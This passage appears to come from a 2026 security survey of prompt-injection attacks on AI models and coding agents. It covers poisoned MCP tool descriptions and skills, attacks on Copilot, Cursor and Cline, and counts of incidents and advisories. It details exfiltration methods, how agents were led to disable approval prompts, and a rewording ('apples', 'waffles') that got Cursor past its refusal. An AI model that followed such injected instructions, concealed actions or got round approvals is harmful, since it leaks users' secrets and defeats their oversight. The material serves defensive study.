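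*AgentWorm* (2026) claims the first fully autonomous attack chain in a "production-scale ecosystem" of agents, from the first infection through lasting control of the agent to spread over several hops. Agents accepted hostile instructions as legitimate updates from the agents they worked with. The setting is closer to real use than an assistant on a laptop, but this was still the researchers' own experiment.

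No public report appears to describe a prompt that copied itself from one stranger's assistant to another's outside such tests. *Compositional Threat Analysis*, published in August 2026, says Morris II showed that such a worm was feasible but was not seen on public email systems. This may be partly because a worm needs many assistants that read strangers' text and send messages without approval, and products differ in how much of this they allow. Agents like OpenClaw, which work through a mailbox while the user is away, meet more of these conditions than the email assistants of 2024 did.

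## Tool descriptions and skills, from 2025

Poisoned emails and web pages affect an assistant only if it reads them. A user can also bring in an outsider's text by adding a tool that somebody else built. The supplier writes a description of what the tool does, and the application usually puts that description in the model's context before the user asks for anything. The supplier can therefore instruct the model even if nobody uses the tool. For example, if Nora connected a tool that looks up building regulations, its description could include a rule about how her assistant should send email.

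### ChatGPT plugins in 2023

OpenAI added plugins to ChatGPT in March 2023. A plugin let the model call an outside service, such as a flight search. Its developer wrote two descriptions, one for people browsing the plugin store and one for the model, and the two could differ.

In *LLM Platform Security*, Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023) examined 268 plugins from the store. They read each plugin's files and tried out the plugins that looked risky. They grouped possible attacks by the parties involved, any of which could be the attacker. For instance, the platform could answer a request that the user had meant for a plugin.

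| Parties | What a plugin could do | Plugins with this capability |
|---|---|---|
| Plugin and user | Collect users' data | 35 |
| Plugin and user | Take over a user's account on another service | 27 |
| Plugin and user | Manipulate users, for instance with slanted recommendations | 37 |
| Plugin and platform | Take control of the model's session | 6 |
| Plugin and plugin | Capture requests meant for another plugin | 12 |
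| Plugin and plugin | Capture all requests on a topic | 14 |

These counts cover risky capabilities, some of which may have come from bugs or careless design. The description of AMZPRO, a plugin for writing Amazon product listings, included an instruction to always reply in English. With AMZPRO enabled, ChatGPT answered an Urdu request in English, even though it never called the plugin. The effect was harmless, but a hostile instruction could have reached the model the same way.

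Expedia's plugin description told ChatGPT to use Expedia for every travel question. When the researchers also enabled two rival travel plugins, ChatGPT still used Expedia without asking which one the user preferred. Expedia presumably saw this as marketing, like the companies that later planted recommendations in assistants' memories.

OpenAI told Iqbal and colleagues that their findings did not pose a security risk to the platform. The researchers disagreed, and recommended isolating plugins from one another and having the platform host the plugins' code so that it could review every update.

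### Three attacks through MCP

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, made outside tools much easier to connect. An application connects to one or more MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools. Each server sends the names and descriptions of its tools, and the application adds them to the model's context. When the model calls a tool, the server runs it and returns the result.

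Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) demonstrated attacks on the agent in the code editor Cursor. The company built a tool that added two numbers but also required a "side note". The tool's description told the model to read two private files and copy them into the side note, claiming that the tool would not work otherwise. One file held the user's key for logging in to other computers, and the other typically holds passwords for other MCP servers. The description also told the model to distract the user with an explanation of the arithmetic. Cursor's agent complied, and its call to the tool sent the files to the attacker's server. Because the tool call itself carries the data out, this attack needs no image or link.

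In another experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor's agent to a trusted server that sent email and a malicious one that offered only the addition tool. The addition tool's description contained the false claim that all emails had to go to a certain address for technical reasons. The agent sent the user's email to that address, even though the user had named a different recipient. It never called the malicious tool. Invariant Labs calls this "shadowing", because one server's text changes how the model uses another server's tool.

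A supplier can also change a description after the user has approved it, which Invariant Labs calls a "rug pull". The company described this attack but did not report testing it.

| Attack | What the model reads | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | The full description, including the order to copy private files | A request to approve the addition tool, without the copied files, then an answer about arithmetic |
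| Shadowing | A false rule about email in the addition tool's description | An ordinary use of the trusted email tool, with the wrong address only in the details of the call |
| Changed description | New instructions from a server the user has already approved | Nothing new, unless the application asks for approval again |

Willison connected these attacks with the confused deputy problem. Asking for confirmation helps little if the dialog doesn't show the data being stolen. Invariant Labs recommended showing users the full description and storing a digital fingerprint of the approved version so the application could detect any change. The fingerprint doesn't protect against a description that was already malicious when the user approved it.

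The attacker also has to persuade someone to connect the server, which is harder than sending an email.

### How often poisoned descriptions work

In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested poisoned tool descriptions with tools from 45 real MCP servers. In each of 1,348 cases, they added a poisoned tool to the tool list in the model's context, gave the model an ordinary request and recorded its next tool call. They counted an attack as successful only if the model used a legitimate tool to do what the attacker wanted. The table gives average success rates across 20 model settings.

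| What the poisoned description does | Example | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a value in the call the user asked for | An email goes to a different recipient | 46.7% |
| Adds a step to a request for the poisoned tool | The user asks for the time, and the model reads a private key | 36.7% |
| Adds a step to a request for another tool | The user asks for a new file, and the model reads a private key as a "security check" | 26.7% |

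Changing a value may work best because the call otherwise matches the user's request. Average success rates for individual models ranged from 5.1% for Qwen3-14b with its reasoning mode off to 72.8% for o1-mini. Models rarely recognised an attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in less than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, it was usually because the model ignored the instruction.

Wang and colleagues also copied attacks from InjecAgent, which work through tool results, into tool descriptions. The attacks' success rate on Qwen3-8b fell to 0.1% or less. Unlike a tool result, a description appears alongside many others and has to specify when its instruction applies. The descriptions that worked gave a condition, an action and a plausible reason. Adding an override raised the average success rate by at most 2.6 percentage points.

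MCPTox concludes that more capable models are often more vulnerable. Turning on reasoning raised the attack success rate on Qwen3-8b from 14.0% to 41.8%. The effect of model size is less consistent, since the larger Qwen3-14b had a rate of only 27.1% with reasoning on. In *When the Manual Lies* (2026), the five most capable models carried out the attack in over 89% of cases. That is far above the average in MCPTox, so success rates depend heavily on how researchers write the tool descriptions and choose the tasks.

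Both benchmarks used models from 2024 and 2025. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with three newer models on tools offered by web pages. The newer models did somewhat better against most attacks that relied on a tool's wording. The average success rate of one attack fell from 35% to 17%, while another's stayed at 36%. Claude Opus 4.6 completely resisted three of the five wording attacks, but another worked half the time. Two attacks that exploited weaknesses in the protocol still worked 94% and 100% of the time on the newer models, so training models to treat descriptions more cautiously evidently did little against them.

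The software around the model also affects how often attacks succeed. In July 2026, *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.5, in 12 frameworks for building agents. Attacks succeeded in 4.6% of tests with the AG2 framework and 24.1% with LlamaIndex. Both frameworks ran all 810 tests, and the models received the same system prompts and tool definitions, so the difference probably comes from how the frameworks handle tools. AG2's lower rate may not reflect a deliberate defence, and an attacker who wrote descriptions specifically for AG2 might succeed more often.

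### Getting the model to choose a tool

An agent with thousands of available tools can't put every description in the context. The agent first searches the descriptions, much as RAG searches documents, and the model chooses from the top results. An attacker therefore has to get a malicious tool ranked high in the search and then get the model to pick it.

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, built a program called ToolHijacker to write descriptions that do both. The attacker knows what kind of task to target, such as weather questions, but has no access to the victim's model, search system or list of tools. The program works with stand-ins for all three. It looks for a tool document $d$ that maximises

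$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{I}\left[E'\left(q_i,\mathrm{Top}_k(q_i;D'\cup\{d\})\right)=d\right]$$

Here $q_1,\ldots,q_m$ are sample requests, $D'$ is the stand-in list of tools, and $E'$ is the stand-in model, which chooses from the top $k$ results. The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the model picks the attacker's tool and 0 otherwise, so the formula gives the share of sample requests for which the model picks that tool. The researchers needed only five sample requests per task.

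As in PoisonedRAG, the attacker's text has two parts, $R \oplus S$. $R$ describes the task in general terms so that the search finds the tool, and $S$ gets the model to choose it. One version of ToolHijacker writes $S$ by having a language model propose variations, testing them on the stand-in and developing the best ones further.

GPT-4o chose the attacker's tool for 96.4% of requests with 199 genuine tools available, and for 85.1% with 9,650. A plain instruction to pick the tool worked 4.1% of the time with the smaller set and 27.4% with the larger one. On one task, $R$ alone succeeded 5% of the time, $S$ alone 63%, and the two together 99%.

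Shi and colleagues tested eight models, none newer than 2024, so the rates may not apply to current agents. Suppliers who aren't criminals may also want agents to choose their tools, as Expedia's plugin showed. The harm depends on what the chosen tool does with the request.

### Skills and the Claude Cowork attack

A skill is a folder of written instructions for an agent, often with scripts the agent can run. Anthropic introduced skills for its coding agent Claude Code in October 2025, and other companies' agents adopted the format. The agent reads a short description of each skill when a session starts, then loads the full instructions when a request matches the description. Users install a skill because they want the agent to follow its instructions, so a filter can't reject a file merely for containing instructions.

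PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes an attack on Cowork, an agent for everyday office work, two days after Anthropic released it in January 2026:

1. The user gives Cowork access to a folder of confidential property files.
2. The user uploads a Word document from the internet that looks like a skill. It contains an injection in tiny white letters, so the user sees only normal instructions.
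3. The user asks Cowork to analyse the folder with the skill.
4. The hidden text makes Cowork upload the largest file to Anthropic's file service, using the attacker's access key. Cowork doesn't ask for approval, and the user can see the full command only by expanding a section of the display.
5. The attacker opens the file from their own Anthropic account.

Cowork ran code in a virtual machine that blocked most internet addresses. Willison (2026) points out in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that the list of allowed domains included Anthropic's own. An attacker can also have an Anthropic account, so the list had the same weakness as Superhuman's. Cowork could have blocked this upload by checking whose access key the request contained.

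PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, a small model, for this demonstration. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.5 also leaked customer records after reading a malicious guide. PromptArmor gave no success rates, so these tests don't show how reliable the attack was.

Johann Rehberger had reported the underlying flaw before Cowork existed. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) dates its discovery to October 2025 and quotes PromptArmor as saying Anthropic had acknowledged the flaw but not fixed it. *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reports that Anthropic then began updating Cowork's virtual machine to restrict file access.

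PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a later attack on Microsoft's similar agent, also through a poisoned skill. Copilot Cowork required approval for other sensitive actions but not for sending its own user an email or Teams message, and the attack used this exception to leak files. PromptArmor reports a high success rate even with Claude Opus 4.7.

### Malicious skills in public registries

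Criminals began using skills within months of their introduction. ClawHub, the main registry for OpenClaw skills, let anyone with a week-old GitHub account upload one. In February 2026, The Hacker News reported on an audit by Koi Security in *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users*. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searched two other registries, and *MalSkills* (2026) covered seven registries. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) cites a separate count by the security company Snyk.

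| Count | Registries | Skills examined | Malicious skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security | ClawHub | 2,857 | 341 (11.9%) |
| Snyk | ClawHub | 3,984 | 76 (1.9%) |
| Liu and colleagues | skills.rest and skillsmp.com | 98,380 | 157 (0.16%) |
| *MalSkills* | Seven | 150,108 | 400 (0.27%) |

The percentages differ so much partly because a few people uploaded most of the malicious skills. The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* describes one account with more than 300 malicious skills. Liu and colleagues attribute 54.1% of their 157 cases to a single attacker. A registry's percentage can therefore rise or fall sharply with one campaign.

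The studies also used different standards of proof. Liu and colleagues first used automated checks to select 4,287 suspicious skills, then ran these in isolated environments with fake passwords to see whether they tried to steal anything. Two researchers had to agree on each case. The test would have missed any skill that stayed inactive, so the count of 157 is a minimum.

### Malicious instructions and ordinary malware

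Some malicious skills only require the model to start a harmful program. One skill for arithmetic, called math-calculator, included a script that gave an attacker control of the user's computer. Guo and colleagues found nearly identical code in a malicious Python package. A model that resisted every prompt injection could still run this script, because the user asked it to run a calculator.

Other skills attack through the model itself. Their instructions might tell the agent to ignore its safety rules or hide its actions from the user. An antivirus program may miss such a skill because the harmful part is ordinary English.

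Of the 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed, 110 downloaded and ran outside code without overriding the agent's instructions. Another 16 overrode the instructions without downloading and running outside code, and 8 did both. This suggests that most attackers used the agent as a new way to deliver conventional malware. In the same study, 84.2% of the individual security problems were in the skills' instruction files, but these files can contain commands to download malware as well as prompt injections.

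Fake prerequisites are harder to classify. In Koi's audit, 335 of the 341 malicious skills told users to install another program first, and on Macs that program stole passwords and other data. This is an ordinary scam if the user follows the instruction, but if the agent follows it, the attack also works through the model. Guo and colleagues use a skill of this kind as an example of prompt injection. They report almost no prompt injection in their own collection of 703 malicious skills, but that result depends on not counting the 86.3% that used fake prerequisites.

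### Registry checks and skills that change

The two registries that Liu and colleagues studied responded by removing all 157 skills. ClawHub added a way to report suspicious skills, then began scanning every upload with VirusTotal, Google's malware-checking service. According to The Decoder, ClawHub blocks skills that the scan identifies as malicious, puts warnings on suspicious ones and rescans all active skills daily.

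These checks missed many malicious skills. *MalSkills* found 262 that had not been reported before in ClawHub and two other registries that claimed to run security checks, though the registries had not yet confirmed the findings. Scanners also have more trouble detecting malicious instructions than malicious code. In tests by Guo and colleagues, the best scanner designed for skills found 98.4% of skills with malicious code but did much worse on prompt injection. VirusTotal ranked near the bottom on their broader test set but first when they used only skills from real registries, where most of the skills delivered known kinds of malware.

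A scan also can't detect what an attacker adds later. In June 2026, the security company AIR published a harmless test skill whose instructions sent agents to an outside web address. Constantin (2026) reports in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* that the skill passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA. Hoppe (2026) explains in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* that AIR then changed the content at that address. The skill's own text stayed the same, so daily scans of it would find no change. The claim that the skill reached 26,000 agents comes from AIR, which sells security products.

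Attackers have used delayed changes too. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported that Zenity Labs had found attackers copying existing skills and later adding code to the copies to steal login details. One family had 1.7 million downloads. The number of victims could be much lower, since one person can download a skill several times and some downloads may predate the added code.

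## Code repositories and coding assistants, from 2025

Attackers can reach a coding assistant such as Cursor or Claude Code through poisoned tool descriptions and skills, and through most of the older entry points. It reads project files, the project's dependencies, web pages and tool results, all of which can contain text written by strangers. It can also edit files, run commands and use the keys stored on the programmer's computer. An attacker who gets an email assistant to find private data still needs a way to send it out, but a coding assistant that can run commands can often send it directly.

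Much of the outside text comes through GitHub, a site where many open-source projects keep their repositories. Anyone with an account can usually open an issue on a public project to report a bug or request a feature. They can also propose a code change, called a pull request, which the project's maintainers review and merge or reject.

GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* describes tests of GitHub Copilot in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. The researcher asked Copilot about an issue that contained hostile instructions. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all sometimes followed such instructions instead of answering the question. The models often ignored a plain instruction, but adding a true condition, such as one based on today's date, made them more likely to follow it. Copying Copilot's system prompt and adding a line in the middle also made them more likely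 to comply.

VS Code set the models to vary their answers as little as possible, which suits programming but makes a successful injection easier to repeat. An attacker could refine an issue on a private copy of the project and then post the version that worked. The attack could still fail because the victim's open files would differ from the attacker's.

### Settings that switch off approval

Coding assistants usually ask the user before running a command, but the rules for when to ask are often in a settings file that the assistant can edit. In a recurring attack, the assistant reads text written by an outsider, changes a file that governs its permissions, and then runs a command without asking.

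Johann Rehberger reported a flaw of this kind in Copilot on 29 June 2025 (CVE-2025-53773). Copilot could create and change files in the open project without approval, and it saved the changes to disk immediately. An experimental line in the project's settings file could turn off all confirmations. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* explains how an injection in a source file, web page, issue or tool result made Copilot add that line and then run the attacker's command. Rehberger first had Copilot open the calculator, a common harmless demonstration, and later had it download malware controlled from a remote server. An injection written in invisible characters also worked, but he found such injections very unreliable.

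Microsoft was already tracking the problem and fixed it in its August 2025 updates. Ari Marzuk, who had found the flaw independently, wrote in November that he had bypassed the fix and that Microsoft had released another, according to a post collected by the vulnerability-monitoring site Intruder. By the time Microsoft asked Rehberger for more information, he had found other routes to the same result, such as changing the project's list of automatic tasks or adding a malicious MCP server. He adds in his article that an assistant could overwrite the configuration files of other assistants in the same folder.

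CurXecute (CVE-2025-54135) was a similar flaw in Cursor. *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells* (Abu, 2025) describes it for Aim Labs, the team that found EchoLeak. Cursor keeps its list of MCP servers in a file, and each entry can include the command that starts the server. Cursor ran that command as soon as a new entry appeared.

In Abu's demonstration, the user had connected Cursor to Slack, and the attacker posted a message in a public channel. When the user asked Cursor to summarise their messages, the injected text caused the model to add a server to the list. Cursor wrote the proposed edit to disk before the user could answer, so the attacker's command ran even if the user rejected the edit.

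The official record at MITRE, which runs the public register of vulnerabilities, gives a slightly different cause. Cursor asked for approval before editing certain configuration files but not before creating them, so a project that had no MCP file yet was exposed. Tenable's *CVE-2025-54130* describes the same gap for the editor's settings file.

Aim Labs reported the flaw on 7 July 2025, and Cursor's developers had a patch the next day. The Hacker News (2025) dates the release of the fixed version, 1.3, to 29 July. The official record lists 1.3.9 as the first safe version, so 1.3.9 is the more cautious choice. In August 2025, MITRE's records for both CurXecute and the Copilot flaw listed no known exploitation.

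GitHub's researcher also found that VS Code saved the agent's edits to disk before the user reviewed them. It showed "keep" and "undo" buttons for each edit, but "keep" did nothing. Instructions injected through an issue made the agent replace the command that started an MCP server, and VS Code ran the new command before he could review the edit. GitHub has since stopped the agent from editing files outside the open project and announced a confirmation for edits to sensitive files. The confirmation matters more for Rehberger's attack, because the settings file he used was inside the project.

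### Secrets taken from private repositories and tickets

An attacker can also steal data without running a command. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes an attack on Copilot Chat, the assistant on GitHub's website. The attacker put instructions in a pull request's description as a hidden comment, which GitHub officially supports. When somebody else asked Copilot to explain the pull request, it followed the instructions with that person's permissions, which could include access to private repositories.

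GitHub's Content Security Policy blocked images from outside domains. GitHub displays outside images in a project's documents by fetching them through its own proxy, Camo, which accepts only URLs that GitHub has signed. Copilot could not sign a new URL containing stolen data, so the researcher had GitHub sign one URL in advance for each letter and symbol, and put the list in the hidden comment. Copilot then spelled out the secret as a series of invisible images, and the order of the requests revealed the text to the attacker. ZombieAgent used much the same method against ChatGPT.

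With this attack, the researcher copied the description of an unpublished vulnerability from a private project. He also had Copilot search a victim's code for keys to Amazon's cloud services. GitHub turned off all images in Copilot Chat, which fixed the flaw by 14 August 2025.

Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* attacked Cursor through Jira, which companies use to track tasks as "tickets". Some companies automatically turn customers' support emails into Jira tickets, so an outsider can plant the attack just by sending an email. The attack takes effect when a programmer asks Cursor to help with the ticket.

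Cursor refused when a ticket contained a request for API keys, the passwords that programs use. When the ticket included a request for "apples" instead, Cursor extracted a login token from the repository. To find Amazon keys elsewhere on the computer, the researcher called them "waffles", described the letters they start with and presented the search as troubleshooting. Cursor's protection for files outside the project was on, but it did not prevent reading, so Cursor found the keys. It could then send the data out in a web address or a comment on the ticket.

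The first attack ran in auto-run mode, in which Cursor doesn't ask before each action. Cursor's developers called the problem a "known issue" and advised users to connect only servers that access trusted content. This advice is hard to follow with Jira, because the same server delivers colleagues' tickets and strangers' emails.

### A backdoor in a reviewable change

The attacks above did their damage while the assistant was working. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* (2025) instead used Copilot to propose harmful code for a maintainer to accept. It targeted Copilot's coding agent, which takes an issue assigned by a maintainer and returns a pull request.

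The security company created a small web application and opened an issue asking for Spanish and French versions. The issue contained a hidden, forged conversation in which the assistant had already agreed to further requirements, including one to run a "security" script and never mention it. Copilot's firewall allowed the download because the script was on one of GitHub's own domains.

The script changed the project's lock file, a long, automatically generated list of the exact packages to install and where to download them. One address now led to an altered copy of a genuine package, which would let the attacker run commands on the web server. Copilot had an ordinary reason to change the lock file because it was adding languages, and programmers rarely check every address in a lock file.

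Trail of Bits attacked only its own project and did not test whether independent reviewers would notice the change. The attack also needed a maintainer to assign the issue to Copilot and later merge the result. Reading the issue carefully might not have prevented the attack. *Copilot or Coconspirator* describes a related attack in which the maintainer could not see the malicious text when assigning the issue, even by requesting the raw version from GitHub. Copilot then added an exploitable build script to the project.

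Attackers can also target the machine the assistant runs on. Orca Security found that hidden text in an issue could take control of Copilot in GitHub Codespaces, which gives programmers a temporary computer in the cloud. The attack, called RoguePilot, stole a repository access token and let the attacker take over the repository. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft has patched the flaw. GitHub recommends Codespaces for isolating its assistant from the programmer's own computer, but that isolation did not protect the token, which was inside the Codespace.

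### Assistants that start by themselves

Some assistants run unattended. GitHub Actions runs a project's scripts, called workflows, when a certain event happens, such as someone opening an issue. Maintainers use workflows to have a model sort new issues, answer questions or review pull requests. A workflow often has access to the project's keys, so an outsider who influences the model can act with the project's permissions.

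Daelman's *PromptPwnd* describes such an attack on the repository for Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line. A workflow pasted the title and text of each new issue into Gemini's prompt. The model could use only four commands, for printing text and for viewing, editing or commenting on issues. But an injection could make it edit the project's access keys into the public text of the issue. Daelman's colleagues at the security company Aikido tested this on a private copy with no real keys, and Google fixed the workflow within four days of their report. Aikido says at least five Fortune 500 companies had the same weakness, but it doesn't name them.

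Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)* counts more than 12,000 public workflows that use Anthropic's ready-made component for running Claude and more than 1,000 that use Google's for Gemini. Most of these workflows may not be vulnerable, because the components from Anthropic and OpenAI run by default only when the person who triggers them has permission to change the repository. Google's component has no such check, so each maintainer has to add one.

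Maintainers can relax the default, and Wiz found ways around the looser rules. If a workflow allowed all bots, the components accepted any account whose name ended the way bot names usually do, even one the attacker had just registered. Some workflows trusted only Dependabot, GitHub's bot for updating packages. In another confused deputy attack, an attacker could post a comment that made Dependabot redo its work on the attacker's pull request, and the workflow then treated Dependabot as the account responsible. OpenAI removed Dependabot from its trusted accounts and added a finer setting for bots, and Anthropic clarified its documentation.

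Wiz also showed that a model can leak a key while refusing to reveal it. Claude had to read a file to recognise that it held a secret, and with detailed logging on, the workflow's log recorded the file's contents. Outsiders can read that log in a public repository.

*GitInject* (2026) ran eleven attacks on live workflows with agents from four providers and identified configuration files as the central weakness. Coding agents read certain files in a repository as guidance from its owner. When a workflow loads these files from a pull request, the agent treats an outsider's version the same way before any maintainer has accepted it.

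*Researchers Hijacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Using GitHub Comments* (VibecodedThis) reports that the researcher Aonan Guan attacked workflow agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub through titles, issue texts and comments. All three companies paid him a bounty, but none published an advisory, so maintainers may not learn of the flaws.

### The Cline compromise

The compromise of Cline in February 2026 reached real users. Cline is an open-source coding assistant with over five million installations, mostly as a code editor extension. On 21 December 2025, its developers added a workflow in which Claude analysed new issues and could run shell commands. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the workflow.

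The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw within days. The workflow had little access of its own, but Khan's *Clinejection* explains how an attacker could get from there to the keys Cline used to publish its software:

1. The attacker opens an issue whose title looks like an error message from a tool. It tells Claude to install a helper package before continuing.
2. Claude installs the package, which contains a script that runs automatically.
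3. The script fills the project's cache, a store of files that workflows reuse to save time, with more than 10 GB of junk. GitHub then deletes the genuine entries.
4. The script puts altered files in their place.
5. That night, the workflow that publishes test versions loads the altered files, which run the attacker's code and steal the publishing keys. The same keys can publish the main version.

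In Khan's tests on a copy of the project, Claude Opus 4.5 installed the package every time. In Gray Swan's competition, only 0.5% of attempted attacks on the same model succeeded. Coding agents routinely install missing packages, and the harmful instructions were in the package's script, which Claude ran without reading first. Testing whether a model will leak a secret doesn't cover attacks through package installation.

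Khan reported the flaw on 1 January and tried several more times to reach Cline. He made it public on 9 February, and the developers removed the workflow within 30 minutes. They also tried to replace the publishing keys but deleted the wrong one for npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. On 17 February someone used the npm key they had left active to publish a new version of Cline's command-line program.

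Rizwan (2026) gives Cline's account in *Post-mortem*. The new version was available for about eight hours and also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate agent that users had not asked for. Cline's own program was unchanged, and the editor extensions were not affected. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* cites the security company StepSecurity, which counted roughly 4,000 downloads. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reproduces a headline that gives this figure as the number of machines, though there were probably fewer machines than downloads.

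The evidence that the theft began with a prompt injection is strong but partly indirect. Khan saw signs of altered cache files from 31 January to 3 February and thought the issue workflow was the most obvious way in, but could not confirm it. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* attributes the theft "with HIGH confidence" to someone who found Khan's public test repository and used his method on 27 January. At that point, Khan had not yet published his article or received an answer to his report.

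Cline has since removed its AI issue workflows and stopped using caches in workflows that handle publishing keys. It also replaced the permanent npm key with a system that ties each release to a specific workflow run.

### What an approval prompt can stop

GitHub calls user confirmation the "primary defense" against injected actions in VS Code. The confirmation prompt lets a person stop a command regardless of what the model has read. In Zenity's search for Amazon keys, auto-run was off, and Cursor stopped for approval before sending them. But asking about every action would be tedious, as GitHub acknowledges, so VS Code makes exceptions that attackers can use, such as reading files without asking.

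| Why approval failed | Example |
|---|---|
| The action needed no approval | Copilot could change its own settings file |
| The software misjudged the action as safe | VS Code fetched an attacker's web address that contained GitHub's domain name |
| The action took effect before the answer | Cursor started an MCP server while the edit was still a proposal |
| An old approval covered new content | Cursor ran a changed command for an MCP server that the user had approved earlier |
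| The user had turned approval off | Cursor followed a Jira ticket in auto-run mode |
| Nobody was there to ask | Claude ran commands in Cline's workflow |

The web address worked because VS Code skipped the confirmation prompt for trusted sites and treated any address containing a trusted site's name as trusted. VS Code now asks the user before fetching any new address. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025) describes the changed command, which works like the "rug pull" that Invariant Labs had warned about. Better software can close the first four gaps, and GitHub and Cursor have closed several of them.

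Companies don't always regard a missing approval prompt as a security flaw. PromptArmor's *GitHub Copilot CLI Downloads and Executes Malware* describes a prompt injection that made Copilot's command-line version download and run a program without asking the user. GitHub confirmed the finding but called it a known issue that did not present a significant security risk.

Better software helps less if users approve actions by habit or turn off the approval prompts. Zenity calls auto-run "a common configuration, as approving every tool call is exhausting". That is plausible, but it isn't a measurement. The published demonstrations don't show how often users do this either, because the user was usually the researcher. Even an attentive user may not have enough information to judge a request, since a prompt normally shows the action the assistant proposes but not whether it stems from the user's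 request or from a stranger's ticket.

In a 2026 test that reached other people's assistants, the security company Tenet planted fake bug reports in Sentry, a service that collects error messages from software. Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports Tenet's claim that assistants at more than 100 organisations ran its harmless test code. Either somebody approved the command or the assistant did not have to ask, so the approval prompt did not protect them. Tenet's figure doesn't give a success rate without the number of organisations it targeted. Sentry then blocked the specific text that Tenet had used.

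## How often the patterns recur in incidents, software flaws and the open web

Most of the attacks described so far were published because somebody found them striking, so they give little idea of how common such attacks are. In 2026 several research groups published counts of attacks, software flaws and web pages with injected text. These counts cover many more cases, though each counting method misses something.

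### Attack chains from 2023 to 2026

Brodt and colleagues reviewed 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026 and recorded which of seven stages each attack included. The stages come from the "kill chain", a model security analysts use to trace an intrusion from initial access to final damage. The last column shows the sums of the entries in the paper's main table.

| Stage | What happens | Cases out of 36 |
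|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The injected text gets into the context | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The text overcomes a rule or safeguard that would have stopped the model | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The text has the model find out which files, tools and data it can reach | 1 |
| Persistence | The text stays where the application will read it again | 17 |
| Command and control | The application keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker | 2 |
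| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to another agent, app, user or device | 11 |
| Actions on objective | The attacker gets a result, such as stolen data | 36 |

Persistence is close to what this report calls a stored instruction, and lateral movement includes self-copying. Data theft was the most common outcome, occurring in 20 cases. Reconnaissance is rare because attackers usually know which product they are targeting and can plan the later steps in advance.

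The number of stages per attack rose over time:

| Period | Cases | 2 stages | 3 stages | 4 stages | 5 stages | Four or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 3 |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 7 of 12 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 15 of 21 |

The paper's totals for attacks with four or more stages differ slightly. Its table gives 22, its abstract gives at least 21, and its introduction gives at least 15 against production systems.

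The trend doesn't show that the typical attack became more elaborate. The researchers chose prominent cases, most of them demonstrations by other researchers, and by 2025 a simple two-stage attack was hardly worth publishing. The 2023 group has only three cases, and the difference between the later shares, 58% of 12 cases and 71% of 21, is too small to mean much with so few cases.

The coding criteria are also loose. An email counts as persistent if a later search can find it, so EchoLeak is coded with a persistence stage even though a single retrieval was enough. Excluding this kind of persistence leaves four or more stages in 5 of the 12 cases from 2024 and 12 of the 21 later ones. The table also lists ForcedLeak as an override, although its injected text contained no override.

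The change in targets is easier to trust. None of the cases before 2025 involved a coding assistant, while seven of the 21 later ones did. No attack from 2023 involved persistence or lateral movement, which makes sense because products then had little memory and few connected tools.

### Flaws in open-source packages

GitHub keeps a public database of security advisories, which describe flaws in software packages and list the affected versions. Flaws don't have to be newsworthy to be included, so the database covers many that people outside the project would otherwise not hear about. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) searched it for terms related to language models and found 295 advisories from January 2025 to January 2026. About four in five already had a fix.

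The researchers excluded 35 advisories for packages that had little to do with language models, then drew 100 at random from the remaining 260. Two people independently labelled each one using the 2025 edition of OWASP's list and settled their disagreements by discussion. An advisory could have more than one label.

| OWASP category (2025) | Advisories out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Supply chain | 44 |
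| Excessive agency | 20 |
| Prompt injection | 18 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 17 |
| Unbounded consumption | 17 |
| Improper output handling | 12 |
| Data and model poisoning | 7 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 1 |

The supply-chain label covers ordinary mistakes in components that other software depends on, such as a service that lets anyone use it without logging in, as well as tampering by attackers. The figure of 44 is therefore not a count of packages that attackers had tampered with. Because the sample is small, the share for prompt injection among all 260 advisories could be from about 12% to 24%.

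The combinations of labels are more informative about how attacks work. Thirty-seven advisories had several labels, and seven of them combined prompt injection, improper output handling and excessive agency. In two separate MCP tools, an attacker's text could influence the values in a tool call, which the software then put into a command without checking them. Snyk found a similar route in the tool for Amazon's cloud.

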